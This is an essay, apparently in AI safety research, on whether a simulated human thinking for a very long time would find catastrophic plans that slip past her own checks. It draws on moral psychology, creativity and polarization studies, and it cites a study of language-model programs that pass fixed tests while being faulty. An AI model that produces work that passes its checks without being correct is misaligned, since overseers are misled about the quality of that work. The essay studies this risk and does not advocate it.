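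The risk may also depend less on how much time she has than on how hard her task is. People often stop at the first plan that seems good enough. If one plan in ten really is good enough, a person with m = 0.01 who stops there runs a risk of about one in 10,000, even if she has centuries left. If only one in 10,000 is good enough, she has to search much further, and her risk is about 9%. Both figures assume that all traps look good enough to her. So extra time is much safer when it helps someone do an easy task better than when she needs it to do a hard task at all.

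People might avoid most traps by not looking where traps are likely to be. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* reports that its author considers at most three plans in most planning sessions, and it expects any reflective thinker to avoid ideas that might corrupt her judgment. A commenter answers that people already search this modestly and still invent cults and crazy ideologies, sometimes while honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. This objection seems serious, because a thinker can avoid the kinds of trap she knows about, but the most threatening are those she has no reason to suspect.

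The value of r may also change. In experiments, people's later ideas tend to be less ordinary. She could use up the sensible plans well within a century of thought, and the rest may include a higher share of traps. If one plan in 100 were a trap after the first ten, m would have to fall below 0.00005 instead of 0.0005. *NOVA* (2026), a paper about AI systems that search for new knowledge, describes a similar problem. If the rate of false positives stays fixed while genuine discoveries become scarce, most of the discoveries the system accepts will eventually be false.

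### How much thinking is worthwhile when time is free

Real people usually stop thinking early, and they have good reason to. Vul and colleagues model a person who decides by imagining a few ways the world might be and choosing the action that does best in most of them. With two possible actions, and all levels of difficulty equally likely, guessing at random is right half the time. Imagining one possibility raises that to 67%, and perfect use of everything she knows would raise it only to 75%. If acting takes less than ten times as long as imagining one possibility, and a mistake loses as much as a success gains, she does best over many decisions by imagining just one possibility for each.

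This reason disappears for a human who has a long time to think. Vul and colleagues say that if imagining an outcome takes no time, a person should imagine infinitely many. They also found that across 25 studies, people behaved as if they imagined more outcomes when more money was at stake (a correlation of 0.61). Imagining more outcomes matters most for rare disasters. If a plan goes catastrophically wrong in one imagined future out of a thousand, a person who imagines one future will almost certainly miss the catastrophe, while someone who imagines 3,000 has a 95% chance of seeing it.

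This is a strong argument for more thought, but it applies only to checking plans. In Vul and colleagues' model, the possible actions are fixed from the start, and the person samples imagined futures from a distribution that correctly reflects what she knows. More thought therefore can't add a trap to her options, and she has no blind spots by assumption.

Stroebl and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the search continues but the checking stays the same. They had language models write programs until one passed a fixed set of tests, counting each correct program as a gain of 1 and each faulty program that passed as a loss. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if the attempts used no compute. With a large enough loss, it was best not to try at all. The best number was low partly because the models solved the easy tasks within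 a few attempts. Later attempts therefore went to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

The traps lead to a similar conclusion. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the long-thinking human's checks stay at m = 0.01, that she ranks harmless plans perfectly, and that their true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A missed trap loses 100 units.

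| Plans considered | Average value of the best harmless plan | Chance of disaster | Value minus expected cost of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.01% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.1% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1% | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 9.5% | −5.7 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of plans adds less value than the one before, but multiplies the risk by about ten. The best number of plans to consider here is around 300, but it falls to about six if a disaster does 10,000 units of damage. So extra time is a reason to keep checking plans for as long as it helps, but not to keep searching for more.

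It isn't clear that anyone could follow that advice for a century. She would have to know her own floor, which is hard when she can't see her blind spots. She also can't entirely stop having ideas while she checks. When she finds a flaw in a plan, she will naturally want to fix it, and the repaired plan is a new plan. If she repairs it a thousand times, until she has no objections left, she has run a long search for a plan that passes her own checks. The result could be an excellent plan or one whose remaining flaws all lie in her blind spots.

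## Laboratory experiments on time, harm and risk

In the model of traps and checks, a person carries out a catastrophic plan only because she fails to recognize that it is catastrophic. But she might also see the harm and decide that the goal is worth it. The head of the Parkinson's fund could expect her contagious virus to kill some people and release it anyway, because she thinks Parkinson's will harm many more. For more than twenty years, psychologists have tested whether thinking makes people more willing to reason this way, mostly by hurrying them or making them wait.

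Much of this work tests dual-process theory, the theory that people have two kinds of mental process, one quick, effortless and unconscious, and the other slow, effortful and conscious. The psychologist Joshua Greene applied it to morality, proposing that the quick processes tend to produce judgments based on rules and rights, such as a ban on killing, while the slow ones tend to produce judgments that weigh harms and benefits for everyone affected. If he is right, a person who thinks for a long time may lose a reflex that stops her from hurting people for a large goal. That reflex would be a useful safeguard because it doesn't depend on her finding the flaw in a plan.

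### How experimenters change the amount of thought

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) describes the four usual methods of changing how much people deliberate. Experimenters can set a deadline or make people wait before they answer. They can occupy people's minds while they decide (cognitive load), for instance by having them memorize a pattern of dots. They can tire people out beforehand with a demanding task or a lack of sleep. Or they can tell people to trust their gut or think carefully.

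Only the first method directly controls thinking time, and it rarely changes that time by more than a minute. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (Persson and Tinghög, 2023) reports a large and fairly typical experiment with about 1,500 people online. Half of them had at most 7 seconds for a choice about money and 35 seconds for a moral scenario several sentences long. The other half had to wait that long before answering. On the moral scenarios, the hurried group averaged 21 seconds and the delayed group 49.

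Cognitive load can also make people pay less attention to the question. In a preliminary experiment by Persson and Tinghög, 41% of the people under load failed an attention check, compared with 22% of the others. Persson and Tinghög were reluctant to draw conclusions from the experiment. That seems wise, because someone who hasn't taken in the question can't show us what she would decide with less thought.

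Most of these methods make people think less than usual, whereas the imitated human would have more time to think than usual. Evidence that people behave worse when they are hurried or tired doesn't show that extra time would make them behave better than normal. Experiments that force people to wait before deciding come closest to testing the effect of extra time.

### Harming one person to save more

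The sacrificial dilemma is the nearest laboratory equivalent to doing harm for a large goal. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them is to switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save them is to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of the switch but not of the push. Greene attributes the difference to a strong, quick reaction against the push, which slow thought rarely overrides.

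Early support for this view was indirect. As *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* recounts, Greene and colleagues had 82 people judge dilemmas while searching for digits on a screen. This mental load didn't change their judgments, but it slowed approvals of the sacrifice by three-quarters of a second without slowing rejections. Several later studies found that load did make approval less common.

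*Intuitive deontology?* (Fahrenwaldt, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) combined 731 results from 139 studies. People who relied on intuition were slightly more likely to follow the rule against harm, with an odds ratio of 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26). If people who think carefully follow the rule half of the time, people who rely on intuition follow it about 54% of the time. The effect that Greene predicted therefore seems to exist, but it is small.

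Rehren's smaller meta-analysis, of 68 studies with 14,003 people, is less favorable to Greene. More thought raised approval of the sacrifice by 0.06 standard deviations, which just missed statistical significance. The larger meta-analysis found a similar effect, since its odds ratio of 1.18 corresponds to about 0.09 standard deviations under the usual conversion. But Rehren also found signs that small studies with results against Greene's theory had gone unpublished. One standard correction for this changed the effect to −0.02, and another, which tends to overcorrect, changed it to −0.11. In dilemmas like the footbridge, which Greene considers the proper test, the effect was only 0.03.

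Some experiments had the opposite result. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reports that people under heavy load chose the sacrifice more often than people under light load in dilemmas about taking action, but that load made no difference in dilemmas about inaction.

The kind of dilemma affects people's choices far more than the time they have to decide. Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues (2024), in *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, gave 25 students at most 8 seconds to respond and let another 28 take as long as they liked. In dilemmas like the switch, the hurried students chose the sacrifice 71% of the time and the unhurried students 68%. In dilemmas like the footbridge, both groups chose it 22% of the time. The study is much too small to detect an effect the size of the one Fahrenwaldt and colleagues found, but the difference between the two kinds of dilemma is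 obvious. If this carries over to longer periods, the plans a human happens to consider while thinking for a long time will matter more than any general change in her attitude to harm.

The dilemmas also leave out uncertainty, which is much of what makes drastic plans dangerous in real life. Participants know that the sacrifice will work and that only one person will die. The head of the fund has to estimate how well the virus would work and how many people it would kill, and she could be badly wrong about both. Someone who approves of the switch after careful thought might reject the virus because of that uncertainty.

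Persson and Tinghög used questions that involved less killing, asking about arrangements that might do some good but that many people find repugnant, such as a legal market in kidneys. They expected people in a hurry to object more, but the hurried group accepted 33% of the arrangements and the delayed group 31%, which is not a clear difference. The largest gap was over giving a company executive priority for a vaccine, which 27% of the hurried people and 21% of the delayed people found acceptable, so if anything the wait made people stricter.

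### Thinking about reasons

Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, varied what people thought about instead of how long they thought. They argue that an ordinary sacrificial dilemma can't distinguish someone who cares about the total outcome from someone who doesn't mind breaking rules or who prefers acting to doing nothing. So they used four versions of each of 12 scenarios, in which the action either broke a moral rule or fulfilled one, and its benefits were either larger or smaller than its harms.

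In three experiments with 917 people in total, some participants answered intuitively and others thought of reasons to justify their answers. The table gives the share of rule-breaking actions they found acceptable.

| Experiment | Benefits larger, gut | Benefits larger, reasons | Costs larger, gut | Costs larger, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (165 people) | 44% | 42% | 26% | 23% |
| Second (249 people) | 44% | 43% | 15% | 11% |
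| Third (503 people) | 39% | 35% | 13% | 10% |

In every experiment, thinking of reasons made people's answers across all four versions depend more on moral rules, by 0.36 to 0.54 standard deviations. The effect was several times as large as those in the two meta-analyses, and in the opposite direction from what Greene's theory would suggest. Thinking of reasons had no consistent effect on how much the answers depended on consequences.

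The last two columns matter most for a quantilizer's safety, because they concern actions that break a rule and do more harm than good. Acceptance of these actions fell in all three experiments, though the drops are small and could be partly due to chance.

Both groups spent roughly half a minute on each dilemma, so the difference probably didn't come from extra time. In the third experiment, another group paused to think about their gut feelings and were no more sensitive to rules than people who just answered. A person with a century to think could spend it on either activity.

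Sensitivity to rules isn't the same as caution, because some of the rules in these scenarios required people to act to prevent harm. People who thought of reasons were more willing to obey such a rule even when acting would do more harm than good (64% against 56%) in the first experiment, but not in the second. The people who thought of reasons also knew they would have to explain themselves afterwards. Someone alone in a stopped world has nobody to explain herself to, unless the designers tell her that people will read her reasoning.

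Habitual reflection may have a different effect from thinking up reasons on request. In two studies with 883 people, Gouiran found that reflective people were more tolerant of moral violations in general, which helped to explain why they judged sacrifices permissible. But reflective people may differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't show that more time would make any one person more lenient.

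### Cooperation, generosity and honesty

Someone who approves of a sacrifice in a story gives up nothing, so it helps to look at experiments with real money. In one common type, each player can keep her money or contribute it to a pot that benefits the whole group. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 cooperation experiments with a total of 29,315 participants and found that relying on intuition increased cooperation by 2.19 percentage points on average.

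That average depended on six experiments in which participants were told to follow emotion over reason, which they may have taken as a hint to be nice. Without those six, the difference was 1 point and not statistically significant. Kvarven and colleagues calculated that a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

The results for generosity are even closer to zero. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) combined 60 experiments in which 12,574 people could give money to another participant or a charity. Promoting intuition made people significantly more selfish in eight experiments and significantly more generous in five, and had no clear effect in the other 47. The average effect was −0.015 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.070 to 0.041. Opposite effects on different people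 could average out to near zero, but Fromell and colleagues looked for differences by gender, the size of the stakes and several other factors, and found little.

The results differ when the help is hypothetical. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, presented 150 people with everyday situations in which someone needs help and the participant is busy with something important. People given only 3 or 1.9 seconds to press a key chose to help more often than people with no time limit. The near-zero effects found with real money are a reason not to read much into these hypothetical choices.

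Time did affect how people divided money in Persson and Tinghög's experiment. In one choice, participants could give themselves and a stranger 10 units each, or keep 10 and give the stranger 18. Of the hurried people, 64% chose the equal split, compared with 56% of those who had to wait. The people who waited were also less willing to take 2 extra units for themselves when it would cost the stranger 6. In both cases, waiting made people care more about the total, which meant being kinder to the stranger here but can also justify pushing someone off a footbridge to save others.

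The clearest evidence that thought prevents bad behavior comes from experiments on lying. Typically, people roll a die in private and receive money according to the number they report. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, 2019) combined 73 experiments with a total of 12,711 people. When a lie hurt only something abstract, such as the research budget, making people rely more on intuition, for example by hurrying or tiring them, raised the odds of lying by 46%. If 30% of people would normally lie, that increase would bring the share to about 39%. When the lie hurt a concrete person, such as another participant, intuition had no clear effect.

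The victims of a catastrophe would mostly be people whom the planner will never meet, so if careful thought protects abstract victims more than concrete ones, long thought might help where help is needed. However, only 16 of the 73 experiments had a concrete victim, and the difference between experiments with abstract and concrete victims fell just short of statistical significance. Köbis and colleagues also left out experiments that compared ordinary conditions with extra deliberation, so their result is good evidence that people lie more when they can't think properly, but not that they would lie less after thinking for a month.

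### Harm that people think is deserved

Experiments on punishment let participants hurt someone on purpose. In the experiments in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024), people played 20 rounds of a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or exploit the other. After each round, a participant could pay a small amount to take ten times as much from the other player, who was secretly a computer program.

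In the first experiment, half of the 206 participants had a 5-second limit. Participants who had cooperated were less likely to punish an exploiter when hurried than when not. But hurried participants were more likely to punish a player they had just exploited, and they punished more for no apparent reason. In the second experiment, with 508 people, a 30-second wait made participants punish exploiters more, including participants who had not cooperated themselves.

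More thought seems to have reduced senseless harm and increased harm that people felt they could justify. If the pattern held for serious harm, a human who thought for longer would have fewer accidents but would be more determined to hurt someone once she had concluded that they deserved it. That is a big extrapolation from an experiment in which the stakes were cents and punishing exploiters arguably did some good.

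What people thought about mattered here too. In the third experiment, all 527 participants waited 30 seconds. Those told to consider what punishing would cost them punished exploiters less than those told to consider how fair the other player had been. Experiments with other bargaining games have had conflicting results on whether a delay makes people more or less willing to punish unfairness.

Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, reviews the field, including work on cooperation, honesty and moral judgment, and finds self-preservation to be a common theme. Intuition leads people to avoid harm to themselves, to avoid harming others and to dislike ending up with less than others. People are most reluctant to harm others when doing so might put themselves at risk. If part of this quick restraint is fear for themselves, a century of thought could weaken it, because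 an imitated human would have time to work out whether she was in danger. None of the experiments tested this directly.

### Taking risks in a hurry

A person who would never harm anyone on purpose might still take a terrible risk. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 results from 83 papers, with 65,574 people. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5% of the results and reduced it in 61.5%. So in most of the results, people took more risk when they had more time, though this count doesn't measure how large the effects are.

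Time pressure tended to reduce risk-taking when people had read a description of the risk, compared with when they had learned about it from experience. A human who thinks for a long time but can't run experiments has only descriptions and her own reasoning to go on, so the results where hurry makes people more cautious may be more relevant to her. Belli and colleagues also suggest that culture matters when people face possible losses. Hurry may make people take more risks in places where they worry most about economic and physical security, and fewer where they have the resources to cope with a loss.

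Experiments that look at gains and losses separately don't agree either. In two experiments, *Tempus Fugit* found that time pressure had no effect on gambles with only gains, but made people more risk-averse in gambles with only losses. Other researchers compared time pressure with a forced delay, and in all four of their experiments hurried people took more risks with losses. Hurried people were also more cautious about gains, but this result was less reliable. The disagreement about losses matters because someone trying to cure a disease can easily see every year without a cure as a loss.

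Some of these contradictions may arise because people in a hurry make mistakes that look like preferences. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) similarly found, in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, that people with lower cognitive abilities make more errors in risky choices but don't want more or less risk than other people.

For example, suppose a careful person picks the safer of two gambles 90% of the time. If hurry makes her guess at random in one choice out of five, she will pick it only 82% of the time and look bolder than she is. The same guessing will make someone who normally picks the riskier gamble 90% of the time look more cautious. Hurry did cause some confusion in Persson and Tinghög's experiment, where 18% of the hurried people divided money in ways that fitted no consistent preference in the model, compared with 13% of the delayed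 people.

If extra time mainly removes errors of this kind, it makes a person less likely to cause harm by mistake, but more likely to act on what she actually wants, even when that is dangerous.

### From ten seconds to a century

We could infer little about a century of thought even from a reliable effect in these experiments, because nobody has measured how the effects grow over such periods. Ten seconds must double about 28 times to reach a hundred years. Suppose each doubling multiplied the odds of approving a sacrifice by 1.18, the ratio that Fahrenwaldt and colleagues found. A person who was evenly split after ten seconds would then approve 99% of the time after a century. If the odds instead rose by that ratio only once, within the first minute, she would stay at 54%.

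The experiments are compatible with both. The second seems more likely for this effect, because people spend much of the first minute understanding the question and getting over their initial reaction, which they only need to do once. But years of thought could have other effects, such as a change in her whole moral outlook, that would never show up in a minute.

The experiments also compare averages, but a quantilizer's safety depends on rare, extreme behavior. Suppose that a person's willingness to do something terrible varies along a bell curve, and that she acts only when it passes a threshold that she reaches once in a million occasions. If thinking shifted the whole curve toward the threshold by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly the effect in the larger meta-analysis, the probability that she acts would rise to about 1.6 in a million. If thinking made the curve 10% wider without moving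 its center, the probability would rise to nearly 8 in a million. A comparison of averages would miss this second change, which is the more dangerous one. It would also miss a large gain in safety if thinking made the curve narrower.

The stakes in these experiments were low. Participants in Persson and Tinghög's experiment earned about £2.30 each, and those in the first punishment experiment started with 4 euros. Participants had nothing at stake in the sacrificial dilemmas, and Rehren's meta-analysis covers only what people thought someone should do, excluding studies that asked what they would do themselves. Many people who call the push permissible presumably could not go through with it.

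That gap between judgment and action may be smaller for an imitated human than for someone standing on a footbridge. After her century of thought, she will probably produce a written plan for others to carry out, so she never has to push anyone herself. In this respect the dilemmas, in which people only press a key, may be more realistic than they look.

A bigger difference is that the experimenters always fixed the options in advance. Participants could only approve or reject the push, whereas someone with a century to think could also look for a way to stop the trolley without killing anyone, or come up with something much more drastic than a push.

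## Experiments on new options and stronger opinions

The head of a research fund has to come up with her own plans, and with more time to think, she could come up with dangerous ones even if her values stayed the same. She could also go from mildly liking one of those plans to being firmly convinced of it. Psychologists have studied both effects, mostly over periods of a few minutes.

### Actions that people in a hurry call impossible

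Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, studied what people treat as possible when they have no time to reason about it. In one of their stories, which Phillips (2017) retells, Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. Participants judged whether it was possible for Josh to hail a taxi, fix the car by banging on it, teleport to the airport, sneak onto public transportation or sell the car for a ride. The stories included 144 actions in total, some ordinary and others unlikely, irrational, immoral or physically impossible. Half of the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the others had time to reflect.

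People in a hurry often denied that it was possible to do something immoral, such as sneak onto a bus. According to TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, a summary by Phillips, hurried participants called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, and those who reflected rarely did. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives different figures for immoral actions, of up to half in a hurry and a quarter with more time. Haste made no real difference to answers about ordinary actions, so the hurried participants weren't simply guessing.

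Phillips's explanation is that people can't consider every possible action, so they start from a small set of feasible and acceptable ones and ignore the rest. Other research fits this. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed work across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are probable and generally valuable. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value* reports nine experiments with 3,972 people, in which a few candidate actions came to mind because of a stored, low-effort estimate of how good each action usually is.

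If this is right, people in a hurry never consider many harmful options. In the model of traps and checks, a hurried person was fairly safe because she thought of few plans. The filter would make her even safer, because those plans would include fewer traps than a random sample. She might no more consider infecting people without their consent than she would consider teleporting. Cushman suggests in the Harvard article that this helps people behave well, because an immoral act may start to look tempting once they admit they could do it.

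However, the filter weakened within seconds, so someone who thinks for an hour may have lost most of it, and another century would then make little difference. The experimenters also named each action for the participants, so they didn't test how long a filter on what comes to mind unprompted would last. Thinking of an action is much harder than judging one that somebody else mentions, and that filter could last far longer than 1.5 seconds.

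Judging an act possible is also different from choosing it. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, a follow-up from Phillips's laboratory, tested judgments of possibility and acceptability separately. In one of its 12 stories, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and discovers that it contains nuts, which one of the children is allergic to. She could serve ice cream instead, postpone the party for a month, or lie about the nuts. As before, people who answered in haste were more likely to call immoral actions impossible than people who had time to reflect. But when other participants judged whether the actions were acceptable, haste had no significant effect on their answers about the immoral ones.

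Hurried people were more likely to say that improbable, irrational and physically impossible actions were morally impermissible. So reflection made people more tolerant of unusual actions but not of immoral ones, which is roughly what it would mean to become more radical without becoming less cautious. This is reassuring about plainly wicked plans, but less so about the contagious virus, which its inventor might see as just an unusual way to give everyone a free medicine.

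Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the original effect in a registered report, a study whose methods a journal reviews before the researchers collect data. They found that the effect depended on how immoral the action was, for example whether it was killing a person or torturing a child. They also expected a wartime setting to matter, since soldiers may kill enemy combatants, but it didn't change the effect as they predicted. So we don't know how much a good excuse would weaken the filter, which matters because a person who thinks for years has plenty of time to come up with excuses.

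### Whether later ideas are stranger

Creativity researchers have known since the 1950s that people's later ideas tend to be more original than their first ones, which they call the serial order effect. Beaty and Silvia (2012), in *Why do ideas get more creative across time?*, gave 133 students ten minutes to think of unusual uses for a brick. The students produced 13.6 ideas each on average, many of them in the first two minutes. Three raters scored the creativity of each idea without knowing when it had come up. The scores rose with time and then began to level off.

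The effect was almost absent among the most intelligent students, whose first ideas were as creative as their last. Designers would presumably choose someone intelligent to imitate, so her ideas may be unusual from the start and may not become more so with extra time.

Two explanations of the effect have different implications for a century of thought. In the older one, each idea activates others in memory, and attention gradually spreads from familiar associations to distant ones. That process might continue for a long time. Beaty and Silvia argue instead that people start by recalling uses they have seen before, then switch to a better method, such as imagining the brick in pieces. If they are right, most of the gain may come soon after a person finds a good method.

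Having more ideas doesn't always mean having stranger ones. Gonthier and Besançon gave 595 people four such tasks in *It is not always better to have more ideas* (2022). Each person's later ideas were more original than their earlier ones, but people who produced fewer ideas were more original overall and developed their ideas in more detail. Someone who spends a year developing three plans could end up with less conventional plans than someone who lists a thousand.

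The serial order effect is also small. In *“Robust” but Tiny*, Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly (2026) analyzed 4,752 ideas that 202 people came up with for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope, with two and a half minutes for each object. They found the effect with all three of their measures of originality, but an idea's place in the sequence explained at most 3.53% of the variation. It explained 0.10% when they measured originality by how far an idea's meaning was from the object. People whose ideas became more original with one object didn't reliably do the same with the others, so designers probably couldn't use a test like this to find a person whose ideas stay conventional.

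A small average effect can still matter for rare ideas. Barbot and colleagues' largest effect is equivalent to late ideas being 0.38 standard deviations more original than early ones. If originality follows a bell curve and one early idea in 1,000 is strange enough to count as radical, then about 3.4 late ideas in 1,000 would be. But the number of ideas matters much more, since a thousand times as many ideas would include a thousand times as many radical ones even if late ideas were no stranger than early ones.

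Extra time may not produce so many new ideas. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) combined 12 studies that compared short and long time limits. Longer limits made ideas more original but didn't significantly increase their number or variety. *Is more time better for divergent thinking?* (Paek, Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies and found that more time improved overall performance by 0.67 standard deviations, with gains that slowed as the time increased. Still, even one new idea a day would add up to about 36,500 over a century.

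### Options for real problems

Finding a clever use for a brick is different from making a decision, and the participants in these experiments were trying to be original. In *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022) had 477 people list what they could do in more realistic situations. In one, their partner needs an expensive medicine that they can't afford. In another, a friend has trapped her arm in a crevice on a hike with no phone signal. Participants listed six or eight options for each problem, and some then rated their own options.

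Different people thought of similar options at first, but their later options differed more from person to person. Participants also rated the later options as less good and less rational, and their ratings of how moral, normal and probable the options were showed a similar pattern. So when people keep looking for things to do, they seem to move towards less conventional and morally more doubtful options.

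The decline was steady, with a correlation of almost 1 between an option's position and its average rating. But that correlation comes from only six or eight averages and doesn't measure how far the ratings fell. The most drastic option doesn't always come last. One participant's first idea for the trapped friend was to cut off her arm, and the later ideas were to hunker down, do nothing and ask friends for help. Because participants could tell that their later options were worse, they had no reason to choose them. Extra options only become dangerous when a person can no longer tell that they are worse, which seems unlikely after eight options and much more likely after 10,000.

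*Risk preferences in option generation* found that people who like taking risks also think of more risky options. An imitation of a cautious person may therefore be less likely to think of the virus, as well as less likely to release it.

### From minutes to years

The longest sessions in creativity research are much shorter than a year. Lucas and Nordgren ran eight studies for *The creative cliff illusion*, one over several days. Participants consistently expected their creativity to fall over time, but it stayed level or rose. According to Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming* (2021), they asked 165 people who had worked for charities to spend five minutes thinking of ways to raise donations, and other people then rated the ideas. They also ran a cartoon-caption contest in which entrants had up to 15 minutes. Entrants who believed that the best ideas come first submitted fewer captions,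 and fewer of their captions were highly creative.

This mistaken pessimism may limit how far people search in ordinary life. They stop when ideas become hard to find because they take the difficulty as a sign that the good ideas have run out. A person asked to think for a century would have to ignore that feeling, and would then search where people rarely look.

Professional work may follow a different pattern. *Time Course of Creativity in Dance* tracked dancers as they made a piece and found that they had more good ideas early in the session. About two-thirds of those made it into the final performance of the day. Later ideas came more slowly, but the dancers kept a larger share of them. If planning works the same way, a human with a long time to think might spend most of it refining plans from her first week.

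*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* combined 52 studies and found that setting a creative problem aside for a while improved performance by about 0.39 standard deviations. A designer would have to decide whether the long-thinking human can sleep, daydream or work on something else, because this could affect how original she becomes.

Time can also make people think less of their ideas. Researchers asked professional writers and physicists to rate ideas they'd had in a sudden insight, and to rate them again six months later. The writers rated theirs somewhat lower the second time, while the physicists rated theirs the same or higher. Perhaps the physicists could check their ideas against something more objective than taste. If so, it matters a lot whether planning for a research fund is more like physics or more like writing.

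Nobody knows whether a person's ideas would keep getting stranger over hundreds of hours on one problem. The leveling off after ten minutes might be a real limit, or the students might just have been bored with bricks. A serious problem is different because each answer raises new questions, so ideas about it could keep getting stranger for years. For example, someone who thinks of a virus that carries a protective gene could go on to think of one that carries several, and then one that updates itself as the disease changes.

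### Whether thinking makes opinions more extreme

A person who thinks for longer can also become dangerously sure of an old option. In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues found that people's opinions often become more extreme when they think about something without learning anything new. Sadler and Tesser introduced participants to a likeable or a dislikeable partner, then gave some participants time to think about the partner and distracted the others. Those who had time to think ended up liking the likeable partner more and the dislikeable partner less. Tesser and Conlee found that the longer people thought, the more likely their opinions were to become more extreme.

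The usual explanation is that people mostly think of points that agree with what they already feel, so the longer they think, the more support they find for that feeling. This process favors neither caution nor radicalism. A person who is slightly against releasing the virus would become firmly against it, which makes her safer. But her first impression may depend on her mood that morning or on which patient she last met. If thought strengthens whatever impression she starts with, her final views will vary more than her first ones did, which makes rare extremes more likely even if the average stays the same.

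In one experiment, thinking about a subject made people's opinions more extreme when they had four pieces of information to consider, but had no significant effect when they had eight. This may be because complicated subjects give people more points that conflict. A plan to cure a disease involves far more than eight considerations, but after a few years she may have come up with a story in which they all agree.

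Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, proposed that time also affects how much confidence people have in their own thoughts. If so, the effect could reverse. Someone with a few minutes to think finds supporting points easily and trusts them. Someone who has to continue after the easy points run out may struggle and take this as a sign that her case is weaker than she thought. That would usefully restrain a person with a century to think, but it might not last. After a difficult first month, she might find a new line of argument and become confident again.

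The imitated human's attitude to mistakes might matter more than how much time she has. Psychologists have found that people who are afraid of being wrong think more about points against their own view. Some people accept those points and become less extreme, but others refute them and become more extreme. A conscientious person with unlimited time will look for objections, but she will also have time to answer them, so she may still become more extreme.

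### Explaining how a plan would work

One hopeful idea was that people become more moderate when they have to explain how a policy works. In 2013 Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked people about policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants who tried to explain step by step how a policy would produce its effects realized they understood it less well than they had thought. They then took more moderate positions and were less willing to donate to groups that campaigned on the issue. Listing reasons for their position didn't have this effect. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that making people aware of their own ignorance could be enough to restrain strong opinions.

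This result hasn't held up. If it had, designers could have used it by telling the long-thinking human to explain every step of every plan, which she would have time to do. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated two of the experiments in three studies with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again felt that they understood the policies less after trying to explain them, but none of the key effects was statistically significant. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, a record of replication attempts, also lists a 2023 replication by Walker and colleagues, in which people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy.

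Giving reasons doesn't seem to change political views much either. Jack Blumenau tested the common belief that it makes them more coherent, more stable and less polarized, and found little effect, according to PoliSciData's *Why Asking Voters to Explain Their Views Doesn't Change Much*.

The original finding that people notice gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain something did survive. Noticing those gaps could still help a person planning something dangerous. If she realizes she doesn't understand how a virus spreads, she has a reason to leave it alone, even if she is just as keen on curing the disease. But the participants had to answer soon after noticing their ignorance. With another fifty years, she could learn what she was missing, or she could make guesses that feel like knowledge because she has lived with them for so long.

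### Imitating a committee

If one person alone is likely to talk herself into things, designers could imitate a committee instead. If five people each overlooked one trap in 100 and their mistakes were independent, all five would overlook only one trap in ten billion. But when people discuss a plan together, their mistakes soon stop being independent.

Discussion can also make a group more extreme than its members were beforehand. In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, asked people how much risk someone should take in imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for a promising new company. After discussing the dilemmas in groups, they recommended more risk on average than they had before. For a while psychologists called this the "risky shift". But on some dilemmas, such as one about whether a couple with serious disagreements should marry, groups became more cautious.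 Discussion generally pushes a group further in the direction its members already lean, a pattern called group polarization.

Discussion can also make opinions more extreme on subjects other than risk. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that French students who discussed Charles de Gaulle, whom they already liked, came to like him more, while students who discussed Americans became more critical of them. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and other small groups from the more conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before, even when they gave their views privately.

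This happens partly because a group with a shared leaning has more arguments on that side to exchange, so most members hear several new arguments for it and few against. People also like to be at least as committed as those around them to whatever the group values. A quantilizer's safety therefore depends heavily on the committee's initial leaning. Five people who are wary of releasing viruses will probably make one another warier, but a committee of people who have devoted their careers to curing Parkinson's and find the idea exciting could become more willing to release them.

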